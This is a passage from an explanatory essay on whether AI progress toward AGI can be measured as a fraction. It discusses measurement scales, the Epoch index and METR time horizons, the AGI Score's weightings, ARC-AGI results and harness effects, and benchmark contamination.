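h/(R + h) = 8.85 / (6,371 + 8.85) ≈ 0.0014,

or about 0.14%, which is 60 times the share by distance. Someone worried about air resistance might count the air instead. The pressure at the summit is about a third of that at sea level, so roughly two-thirds of the atmosphere lies below the climber. Depending on the measure, then, the climber is 0.002%, 0.14% or 67% of the way, and the arithmetic is right each time.

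### What "halfway" requires

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order matters, so any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero and the unit are conventions, so one can replace every x with ax + b, where a is positive. A ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvin, also has a true zero, so only the unit can change.

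"Twice as capable" makes sense only on a ratio scale. "Halfway" needs a little less. With a start s, a goal g and a present position x, the fraction covered is

(x − s) / (g − s).

Replacing every value x by ax + b leaves this fraction unchanged, since b cancels in the subtractions and a in the division. Water that has warmed from 0 °C to 50 °C is halfway to its boiling point in Fahrenheit too. An ordinal scale isn't enough, because if 0, 5 and 10 only record an order, then 0, 25 and 100 record it equally well, and halfway becomes a quarter of the way.

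Even a good interval scale may measure the wrong thing. Water heated from 0 °C to 100 °C has gone all the way to its boiling point, but turning it all into steam takes more than five times as much heat as warming it did. Measured by heat, it is about 16% of the way to steam.

The percentage of tasks solved is usually worse than an interval scale. Suppose a model can solve every easy problem in a subject and none of the hard ones. It would score 80% on a test with 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones, but 20% on a test with 20 easy problems and 80 hard ones. The mix of difficulties the designer chooses also determines how much the score moves when a model improves. A 20-point gain on a test of 300 problems may reflect broad improvement, or a single new trick that solves 60 similar problems.

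Even the ranking of two models can depend on the test's mix of easier and harder problems. Suppose model P solves 60% of the easier problems and 5% of the hardest, while model Q solves 40% and 20%. P scores higher if the test has equal numbers of each kind, but Q scores higher if it has twice as many of the hardest.

### A straight line and an exponential

Two of the best-known measures of AI progress are meant to improve on a percentage. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen roughly linearly in recent years. METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete, has risen roughly exponentially.

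The index combines many benchmarks, because any single one is too easy for some models and too hard for others. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A computer then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, as long as the sets used for different models overlap. The S-shaped curve σ turns scores into distances. With a slope of 1, a model that matches a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and models that are 1, 2 and 3 units better score 73%, 88% and 95%. Rising from 50% to 73% therefore counts as the same distance as rising from 88% to 95%.

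The zero and unit of Epoch's scale are conventions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. On the original scale, GPT-5 scored about 2.7.

To build the time horizon, METR has skilled people carry out its tasks and records how long they take. It then fits each model's chance of success on a task of length t with

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)).

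When t equals h, the chance of success is σ(0), or one half, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Unlike the index, the horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit.

The table gives the best value on each measure at three dates. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in the last column come from METR's January 2026 table.

| Date | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR time horizon (50% success) |
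|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 126.2 (GPT-4) | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) |
| August 2025 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 214 minutes (GPT-5) |
| February 2026 | 156.2 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 719 minutes (Claude Opus 4.6) |

If March 2023 is the start and February 2026 is the goal, then by August 2025 the field had come 79% of the way on the index (23.8 of 30.0 points) but 29% of the way on the time horizon (210.5 of 715.5 minutes). Using the logarithm of the horizon, which counts doublings, gives 77%, almost the same as the index. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and in March 2026 METR lowered some recent estimates by up to a fifth, but better data would not settle whether to count minutes or doublings.

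The formulas show why. Define K = e^C for each model and E = e^D for each benchmark. Then Epoch's equation becomes

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(log K_m − log E_b)),

which has the same form as METR's. It predicts exactly the same scores as before, so it fits the data equally well, but a model's K grows exponentially whenever its C grows in a straight line. No benchmark result could show that C is the real capability and K is not.

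### Minutes, doublings and money

In 2026 a critic made this point on a forum, arguing that the two famous graphs are nearly the same except for their vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability directly. Part of the argument concerns how long people take to solve problems. A student may need weeks with the textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral candidate in mathematics answers in minutes, yet few would call the candidate a thousand times as capable. If the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty, a steady gain in ability will produce an exponential gain in time horizon.

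The time a task takes also depends on who does it, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular group of people. On some tasks taken from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the outsiders hired for comparison.

Taking minutes literally as units of capability also leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. The 426-minute increase would make this one update a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. The critic admits that the example may be unfair, since the gap is much smaller at an 80% success rate, but similar cases are easy to find on any exponential curve.

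One reply is that employers pay for hours of work, so a system that can do tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much. Another forum writer, who distrusts most benchmark scales, makes an exception for time horizons because they estimate a quantity in the real world. This is a good reason to prefer minutes when estimating how much paid work a system could take over, but a weaker one when estimating how close the system is to AGI.

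Other readers hope for better tests. One recommended a framework that works more like an intelligence test than a school exam and is supposed to predict performance on new tasks. Scores from such tests would mean more, but someone would still have to justify treating each point as an equal step.

Both measures show progress speeding up around 2024, but their agreement is weaker evidence of a real speed-up than it appears, because they may share a fault. By the critic's estimate, the benchmarks in Epoch's index that date from 2024 or later separate models about one and a half times as sharply as the older ones, and many of them test the multi-step reasoning that developers were then training for. Epoch's slopes should correct for the difference in sharpness, but only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. METR's suite similarly combines very short tasks with longer ones, and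 the speed-up begins near the point where the two sets meet. The critic calls this explanation of the speed-up far from conclusive.

Many questions about AI capability can be answered without settling on one correct scale. *Messier* (2026) builds a capability scale from records of individual tasks and checks it against Epoch's index by comparing only how the two rank 74 models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a capability scale to adjust the price of AI services for quality, and the resulting price index is the same whatever zero and unit the scale uses. But measuring what fraction of the way to AGI has been covered requires a scale with equal steps and a known position for AGI, and neither Epoch's index nor the time horizon has an agreed point at which AGI begins.

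### Fifty-seven per cent

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does set an endpoint. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of studies of how people's scores on different tests vary together. The paper leaves out physical skills and selects ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score", so 100% means AGI.

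| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked as tested. Mathematics and reasoning added another 13 points. Neither form of long-term memory, storage or retrieval, improved. GPT-5 lost its retrieval points because it made up facts, and its storage points because a model of this kind stops learning when its training ends. It can use what is in the current conversation, but it keeps none of it for the next one.

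In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also relies on the published profile. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (September 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence and noted that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the proposed dimensions. So the 57% describes a system from August 2025, and we don't know what Astra would score.

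Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, read the total as placing GPT-5 "roughly halfway to AGI". Khoja also co-wrote the definition. But the score, like any percentage of tasks solved, depends on how the tasks are weighted. Speech recognition is worth 4 points, while the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback is worth 1. Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one of many possible choices and say that others could be reasonable. Since GPT-5 scores 10 out of 10 for mathematics and 0 out of 10 for memory storage, the weights could be chosen to give it any total from 0% to 100%.

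Even the number of abilities is disputable. Earlier versions of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treated long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability. Combining them leaves nine abilities, and GPT-5 scores 61% if these are weighted equally. Splitting storage into the three kinds of memory that Hendrycks and colleagues list under it instead gives twelve abilities and a score of 48%. *A minimal dynamical model* sorts eight of the abilities into two groups, mostly acquired knowledge and mostly quick reasoning, and leaves out sight and hearing. Averaging within each group and then across the two gives 56%, so regrouping the abilities sometimes changes the score only slightly.

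### The weakest link

An average also assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability across the board. He replaces the ordinary average of the n ability scores sᵢ with a family of averages,

M_p = ((1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p).

When p = 1, this is the arithmetic average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric average, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. Lower values of p penalise unevenness more, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

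A system with nine abilities at 100% and one at 0% has an arithmetic average of 90% but a geometric average of 0%, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Hendrycks and colleagues describe nearly the same case, warning that a system with a 90% score and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile and not just the total.

Fourati worked from an earlier total for GPT-5 of 58%. His geometric average for it is 16%. GPT-5's memory score of zero would have made that average zero, but he replaces zeros with one millionth to avoid this. Using one thousandth would have given 31%, and one billionth would have given 8%, so the result depends largely on a number meant as a technical convenience.

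To avoid depending on a single p, Fourati averages M_p over all values from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. This is weak support, and the match may mean nothing, because the benchmark's designers could have raised or lowered the scores by choosing easier or harder puzzles.

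The geometric average is useful as a warning, but it doesn't measure the distance left either. Suppose GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed. The arithmetic average would rise by 3 points, from 58% to 61%, while the true geometric average would rise from 0% to 55%. Before the change, a reader who took the 0% literally would have thought that nothing had been achieved.

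Whether a weakness can cancel out strengths depends on which ability is weak and what the system has to do. A person born deaf may get almost no points for auditory processing, but nobody would infer that they lack general intelligence. Someone who can form no new memories usually can't hold an ordinary job, however well they reason. AI developers make up for missing long-term memory by giving a model a very large amount of text to work from at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and expect it to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. If they are right, missing memory limits a system on long projects but hardly matters on short ones, so no single p fits both.

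Their definition is clearer than any average, at least for deciding whether a system is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that it requires a system to match a well-educated adult across the whole profile. GPT-5 therefore does not qualify, whatever its total score.

### Hot, rainy and windy

A more basic problem with counting abilities is that the count can depend on how they are described. A similar problem arose in philosophy, when Karl Popper wanted to explain how science could get closer to the truth even if all its theories turned out to be false. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that Popper's definition of closeness to truth did not work. Tichý proposed counting a theory's errors instead, but Miller answered that the count depends on the words used to state the facts.

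Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A is that it is cold, rainy and windy, and theory B is that it is cold, dry and calm. A is wrong about one condition and B is wrong about all three, so A seems closer to the truth.

We can also describe the same weather in different terms. We keep "hot", but replace "rainy" with "hot if and only if rainy", which is true when it is both hot and rainy or neither. Similarly, we replace "windy" with "hot if and only if windy".

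| Statement | Truth | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | yes | no | no |
| Rainy | yes | yes | no |
| Windy | yes | yes | no |
| Hot if and only if rainy | yes | no | yes |
| Hot if and only if windy | yes | no | yes |

Judged by "hot" and the last two statements, A makes three errors and B makes one, which reverses their order. What each theory claims hasn't changed, because each set of three statements can be worked out from the other.

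An obvious objection is that "hot if and only if rainy" is an artificial mixture of two facts. Miller could reply that "rainy" can be defined as a mixture too. If we call the weather "Minnesotan" when it is hot if and only if it is rainy, then "rainy" means the same as "hot if and only if Minnesotan". Someone who grew up with the word "Minnesotan" instead of "rainy" would find rain the artificial idea.

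The same thing can happen with abilities. In this example, the goal is a score of 100 in both reading and reasoning. System A scores 60 in reading and 100 in reasoning, so its shortfalls add up to 40. System B scores 50 in each, so its shortfalls add up to 100. We could instead describe each system by its reading score and its reasoning score minus its reading score. The goal is then 100 and 0. A, at 60 and 40, is off by 40 on each count, or 80 in total. B, at 50 and 0, is off by only 50. B is closer to the goal by this measure, although A is better at both reading and reasoning.

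### What would make one division better

The main reply to Miller is that some ways of dividing a subject are more natural than others, and that one should count errors only in natural terms. For weather, this can be more than a matter of taste. A rain gauge works without a thermometer, while an instrument for "hot if and only if rainy" would need both. Temperature, rain and wind can also change separately. If the air cools while the rain and wind continue, only one of the three ordinary statements changes truth value, but all three in the other vocabulary do.

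A natural division of mental abilities would have to pass similar tests. Researchers would need to measure each ability without relying on the others, and to improve or damage one without much changing the rest. The same division should also reappear with different test questions and in differently built systems. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has strong support of this kind in people. That support doesn't automatically carry over to AI, because it comes from how abilities vary among people, whose brains are all built in much the same way.

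There is already evidence that the ten abilities overlap in AI systems. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models do worse than most people on Raven's matrices, a visual reasoning test, but score 15 to 40 points higher when the same puzzles are described in words. This suggests that much of what looked like poor reasoning was trouble seeing the pictures properly. Similarly, GPT-5 lost all 6 of its missing working memory points on tasks that involved sight or sound. Those points and its losses on visual and auditory processing make up 16 of its 43 missing points. If better perception would recover most of the 16, the score counts one weakness several times.

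It may be most useful to divide the remaining gap by the work each part requires. In the maze, h\* is the true distance left, which corresponds to this remaining work, while the AGI Score is only an estimate made without knowing the path. After giving their headline estimate of roughly halfway, Khoja and Hiscott try to judge the remaining work. They sort advances into ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, and a change as deep as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They think ordinary work will close every gap except long-term memory storage, which needs a breakthrough. On that view, the 10 points missing for memory storage, out of 43 missing overall, could easily account for most of the remaining difficulty.

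Khoja's forecast that a model will probably pass 95% within a few years depends on these judgments, and some have much better support than others. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. On a test of whether events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to be enough there too, but they had no comparable record of improvement to cite, only the general observation that better models tend to improve at many things at once.

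## Does a higher score show a more general ability?

A higher score on one test would be good evidence of improvement elsewhere if better models reliably improved at many things at once. Whether it is good evidence depends on what the test measures. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. They have to establish it with evidence, because reading the questions isn't enough. They check whether people who score well also do well at other things that need the same ability, and whether scores stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the layout of the answer sheet.

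### Why a test can work for people but not for machines

A ten-minute vocabulary test covers only a few dozen words, but it gives a fair idea of how someone will do at arithmetic or puzzles, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on nearly all others. If a candidate gets the word list the night before, though, a perfect score shows only that they learned the list.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that machines are often in this candidate's position. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well learned the game with abilities they could have used to learn something else. A chess program may get its skill from its programmers or from millions of practice games. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system any level of skill, even if it would cope badly with a new task. Chollet concludes that skill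 at a task does not demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new tasks.

He gives the same answer to the complaint that critics change their standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. He thinks critics were right not to call a chess program intelligent, because the intelligence belonged to the researchers who wrote it. He doesn't object to testing a single skill when that skill is all one wants, as when a firm needs a program to read postcodes.

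Language models are less narrow than chess programs, and those that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor much like the one psychologists find in people. But larger models generally did better, so some of this pattern may come from size and the amount of training that goes with it. If a developer trains a model for one test, its score on that test can rise while its other scores stay the same. The correlation among past models is therefore weak evidence that such a gain shows a more general ability.

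### What else could have raised the score

A more general ability is one of several possible causes of a higher score. Each predicts something different, so testers can separate them.

| What may have raised the score | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model saw the test items in training | Write new items after its training has ended |
| Training fitted the model to the test's format | Keep the problems but change how they look |
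| The model used more computation | Compare systems on the same budget |
| The software around the model improved | Run the old model with the new software, and the new model with the old |
| The model has a more general ability | Look for gains on different tasks that nobody aimed at |

A higher score can have several causes at once, and a check may show how much each contributed. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives an example from computer security. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Those flaws might have been in both models' training data, so OpenAI built a second set from flaws of the previous three months. On that set, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

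The new set may be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had memorised answers. But Astra also had a large lead on the new flaws, so memorising old ones is unlikely to explain all of its improvement. The size of that lead is less certain. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI changed Sol's score from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication, then said it was looking into changing it back. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI did not sell.

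In 2024, researchers at Apple tested whether models' scores depended on the format of the questions. They rewrote school mathematics problems with new names and numbers, and the scores of models at the time fell. Adding one irrelevant sentence to each problem cut scores by up to 65%. New names would hardly affect a pupil who understood the mathematics, though an irrelevant sentence can mislead people too.

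### The missing update

Even if a gain survives all these checks, and the machine can do the task on new items, in a new format and at a reasonable cost, it may still lack the general ability that people associate with the task. They may have been wrong about what the task requires.

Benson-Tilsen argues that when a machine does something that seemed to need general intelligence, we should raise our estimate of how general the machine is and lower our estimate of how much general intelligence the task needs. He calls the second change the "missing update" because he thinks people often leave it out. His example is search engines. Before they existed, no computer could answer a few typed words with a fine poem. Someone who did not know that a person had written the poem, or that searching is a task of its own, could have taken this for a great advance in machine understanding.

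Some invented numbers show how the two updates work together. Before a test, you think there is a 10% chance that a machine has general intelligence and an 80% chance that the task requires it. A general machine would certainly succeed. Any other machine has no chance if the task requires general intelligence and a 50% chance if it doesn't, which makes its overall chance 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The machine succeeds. The probability that it is general is now

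0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.53,

and the probability that the task requires general intelligence is

(0.1 × 0.8) / 0.19 ≈ 0.42.

So your estimate for the machine should rise from 10% to 53%, while your estimate for the task should fall from 80% to 42%. Someone who kept their estimate for the task at 80% would overrate the machine.

A critic can use this reasoning to dismiss any result by claiming that the task must have been easier than it looked. The calculation shows that a success leaves the probability that the machine has general intelligence at 10% only if a machine without it was just as likely to succeed as one with it. Otherwise, dismissing the result is unfair. A critic who believes the two were equally likely to succeed should say so before the test, because the result can't change that critic's estimate.

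Each test the machine passes also makes it harder to deny that it is general. If it passes a second test, independent of the first and with the same odds, the probability that it is general rises from 53% to 92%. Real tests are rarely so independent, because a trick that solves one puzzle may also solve the next. And each time a trick solves a task that people thought required general intelligence, there is less reason to trust them when they say the same about another task.

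Critics could avoid the suspicion by naming in advance a result that would change their minds, but Benson-Tilsen finds this frustrating. He once suggested training a model on text that never mentions angular momentum, a measure of rotational motion, and seeing whether it could learn to reason with the idea from examples. He later called the proposal underspecified. So many later ideas use angular momentum that it is unclear what the experimenters would have to delete. His clearer condition is that a model creates new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often. That is a real commitment, although people could still disagree about whether a concept is good enough.

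### A test of learning

Chollet's own response to the problem was to design a test of learning. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, the contribution of each task to a system's intelligence is

skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over a range of tasks. The difficulty of generalising is higher when the test situations differ more from the practice ones. If two systems reach the same level at a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10 million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition, provided neither knew more at the start. Chollet expresses the quantities through the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs. No procedure can find those lengths in general, so the formula is a guide for designing tests and can't produce an actual score for a model.

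His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI-1, consists of small puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes their usual form. A solver sees three to five pairs of coloured grids, each showing a "before" and an "after". It has to work out the rule and draw the "after" for a new grid, with two attempts and no credit for a nearly correct answer. In one puzzle, the solver has to cut a coloured checkerboard pattern out of a grey background. In another, it has to reflect cyan diamonds across red lines. The puzzles require only ideas that children acquire early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

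People find most of these puzzles easy, but the 100% usually quoted as the human score is the combined score of a group. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of version 1 and together solved all of them. Workers recruited online averaged 77% on a public set. For version 2, the designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, and the average test-taker scored 60%. A model that scored 70% on version 2 would therefore be below the advertised human level but above the average test-taker.

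Chollet wrote in 2019 that a program able to solve ARC at human level would let people program a computer to do a wide range of tasks by demonstration alone. He also listed the test's weaknesses, including that nobody had yet established its validity, meaning how well scores predict performance on other tasks. When an OpenAI model did very well on version 1 in December 2024, he said that passing ARC-AGI was not the same as reaching AGI. He suggested that AGI would be here when people could no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. By that criterion, no single version of the benchmark can show that AGI has arrived, because people might still be able to invent another version that is easy for humans and hard for AI.

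| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 (preview) | about 88% | $4,500 per task |
| 1 | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 per task |
| 2 | Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 per task |
| 2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 per task |
| 2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 per task |
| 2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | — |
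| 3 | March 2026 | Best models at launch | below 1% | — |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% | $26,098 in total |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's features | 99.9% | $18,817 in total |

The fall in the cost of version 1 is partly an artefact. Vahdati and colleagues note that later systems cost less largely because they ran fewer attempts in parallel. The 13% that their survey gives as the best score on version 3 isn't comparable with the lower scores at launch, because it comes from a July 2025 preview with only six games.

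Keeping the test puzzles secret guards against memorisation, but developers can still make huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on those. The winners of a 2025 competition on version 2, who had limited computing power, used hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24%. This is close to what Chollet meant by "buying" skill.

ARC Prize (2025) found signs that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a leading commercial model, had also learned the format. The testing software writes each coloured grid as an array of digits, without naming the benchmark or explaining which digit stands for which colour, but the model referred to the right colours in its reasoning. Its training must have contained a good deal of ARC material, though not necessarily the secret puzzles. Testers could measure how much this familiarity helps by changing which colour each digit stands for. The rule of a recoloured puzzle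 is usually just as hard to find, so any consistent fall in the score would come from the unfamiliar format.

### Two scores on one day

Version 3 replaced the static puzzles with games, which made memory much more important. A model that finds out on move 5 what a button does must still have that information on move 50.

In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had completed a Pokémon game, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages, so the model began to lose its past moves too.

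OpenAI reran the public games with two features from its own products, retained reasoning and summaries of long histories. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same scale.

ARC Prize tried both set-ups with Astra in September. Together with OpenAI's experiment, this is close to swapping the models and software, which would separate the effects of the two.

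| Model, at maximum reasoning effort | Standard software | Reasoning retained and history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (unpublished games) | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both the software and the model made a large difference to the score. Changing the software added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra, while changing the model added roughly 50 to 60 points with either kind of software. The rows are not strictly comparable because the sets of games differ, but the comparison between models is fair on the unpublished games with the standard software, where the new model raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%.

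Greater spending doesn't explain the gain. With the standard software, Astra's most expensive run cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%, while its cheapest cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%. The run with the most reasoning per move was the cheapest, probably because the model wasted less effort on long, confused games. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none". That run should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the better handling of long histories may account for most of the gain.

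OpenAI concluded that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. It said in a footnote that the two settings better matched real use and did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The launch table compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra was tested with OpenAI's features and Sol with the standard software. TNW repeated that comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it.

ARC Prize concluded that the two scores measure different things. The standard software gives every company's model the same plain interface and only its own notes, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under those conditions. The other score measures how well a model plays with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize decided to publish both from then on, and described Astra as a "step-function change" in what leading models can do.

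Which score is more valid depends on the ability being measured. The standard software erases a system's thoughts after every move, which tests whether the system can organise its own memory. But this adds a difficulty that has little to do with learning an unfamiliar game, and the human players kept their thoughts. OpenAI's features are available to any customer and contain no advice about the games, so the 99.9% score is a fair measure of the model and its memory system together.

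Other software can weaken the link between a score and a model much further. Strands Agents, which offers such software, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with the official 30.16%. This is the vendor's own claim, although TNW reports a similar result by Nvidia. If both results are correct, a model from July could already do what the games require once it had suitable tools and memory. But a programmer can also put knowledge of particular games into the software, and the result is then weak evidence of how the model would do in new ones. Researchers at Duke University designed one such system around a few public games. ARC Prize's technical report on version 3 compares Claude Opus 4.6's scores with and without it in two other games. The score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game and stayed at 0% in the other.

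The standard software may not have given all models the same conditions. When Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, against Sol's 7.8%, ARC Prize attributed its lead to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. A few days later, OpenAI got 38.3% from Sol on the public games by changing two settings. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older kind of interface that lacked some features available for Claude. Opus 5 may well reason better, but the gap in the original scores was poor evidence for it.

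Before launching version 3, ARC Prize's staff expected that even an AI able to win the games would need far more exploration than a person. This turned out to be wrong. With OpenAI's features, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. Astra therefore needed little experience of each game, but Chollet's formula for intelligence also divides by prior knowledge, which an action count doesn't measure. Because Astra had an enormous amount of training, its low count doesn't show that it is more intelligent than people in Chollet's sense.

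### From one version to the next

If a higher score on one version of a benchmark reflects a more general ability, the improvement should transfer to the next version. Transfer means improvement on tasks that developers neither trained the model on nor targeted, so the best time to test for it is when a new version comes out, before they have had a chance to prepare.

Models did poorly at first on each new version. The o3 preview scored about 88% on version 1, but a few months later the best commercial models scored less than 10% on version 2. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on version 1 and 68.8% on version 2. In March, The Decoder reported that no leading model had reached 1% on version 3.

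Vahdati and colleagues saw such drops as a sign of a basic weakness. They reviewed 82 approaches and found that systems of every type did two to three times worse on version 2 than on version 1, which they attributed to difficulty in combining several rules. But their own figures already showed smaller drops for the strongest models. Opus 4.6 did only about a quarter worse, and Gemini 3 Deep Think fell from 96% to 84.6%. They objected that closing the gap this way cost $7 to $14 per task, while the best competition entry scored 24% at about 20 cents per task. The weakness did not last, and by July GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 97.5% on version 1 and 92.5% on version 2.

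Scores also drop at each launch because the designers wrote each version to expose what AI systems at the time could not do. If you choose questions because a student is likely to get them wrong, the student will do badly, even after learning a great deal. Low scores at launch therefore show that gaps remained, but they don't show that the gains on the previous version were narrow. Software that kept erasing the models' reasoning also lowered the scores on version 3.

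The full list of scores is better evidence about transfer than the launches are. ARC Prize gives scores on both of the first two versions in 37 cases from June to November 2026. In those cases, every model that scored at least 95% on version 1 scored more than 80% on version 2, and no model below 92% on version 1 scored more than 68% on version 2. The two versions evidently test many of the same skills, which is unsurprising because their puzzles have the same form.

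Version 3 breaks the pattern. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on version 1, and they scored 83.9% and 81.7% on version 2. On version 3, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Skill at still puzzles was evidently not enough for the games. The list includes Astra's score with OpenAI's features but Opus 5's score with the standard software. Differences in software may also explain some of the gap between Sonnet and Inkling, though that gap of 70 points is larger than the difference the software made for either OpenAI model.

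By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100% on version 3, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. The leading models are now close to the maximum score on all three versions, and they reached that level on version 3 within eight months of its launch. This could mean that developers' general improvements eventually help with every kind of puzzle, or that developers learn to train for each kind once they have seen it. We can't tell which from scores after the launch, because everyone knew the format by then.

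Tests outside the ARC family are a better check, and Astra's results there were uneven. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scored 64.6% on a test of scientific work at the computer, compared with Sol's 22.4%, and 41.4% on a test of automating office tasks, compared with 18.1%. On a broad life-sciences test, Astra scored 60.3% and Sol 59.9%. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9. According to TNW, Astra gained about as much on the firm's test of long projects as it lost on economically weighted tasks.

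Astra's record therefore reflected more than skill at puzzle games, since it came with large gains on very different tasks. But whatever improved did not help on every task, as we would expect it to if all intellectual work depended on it. Averages like the Artificial Analysis index can also hide a broad gain if a few setbacks cancel it out.

### When the test itself is wrong

Unlike the puzzles discussed so far, some benchmarks have flaws that make correct answers fail. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real requests to fix or extend open-source software. For each one, a model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests based on the project's own solution.

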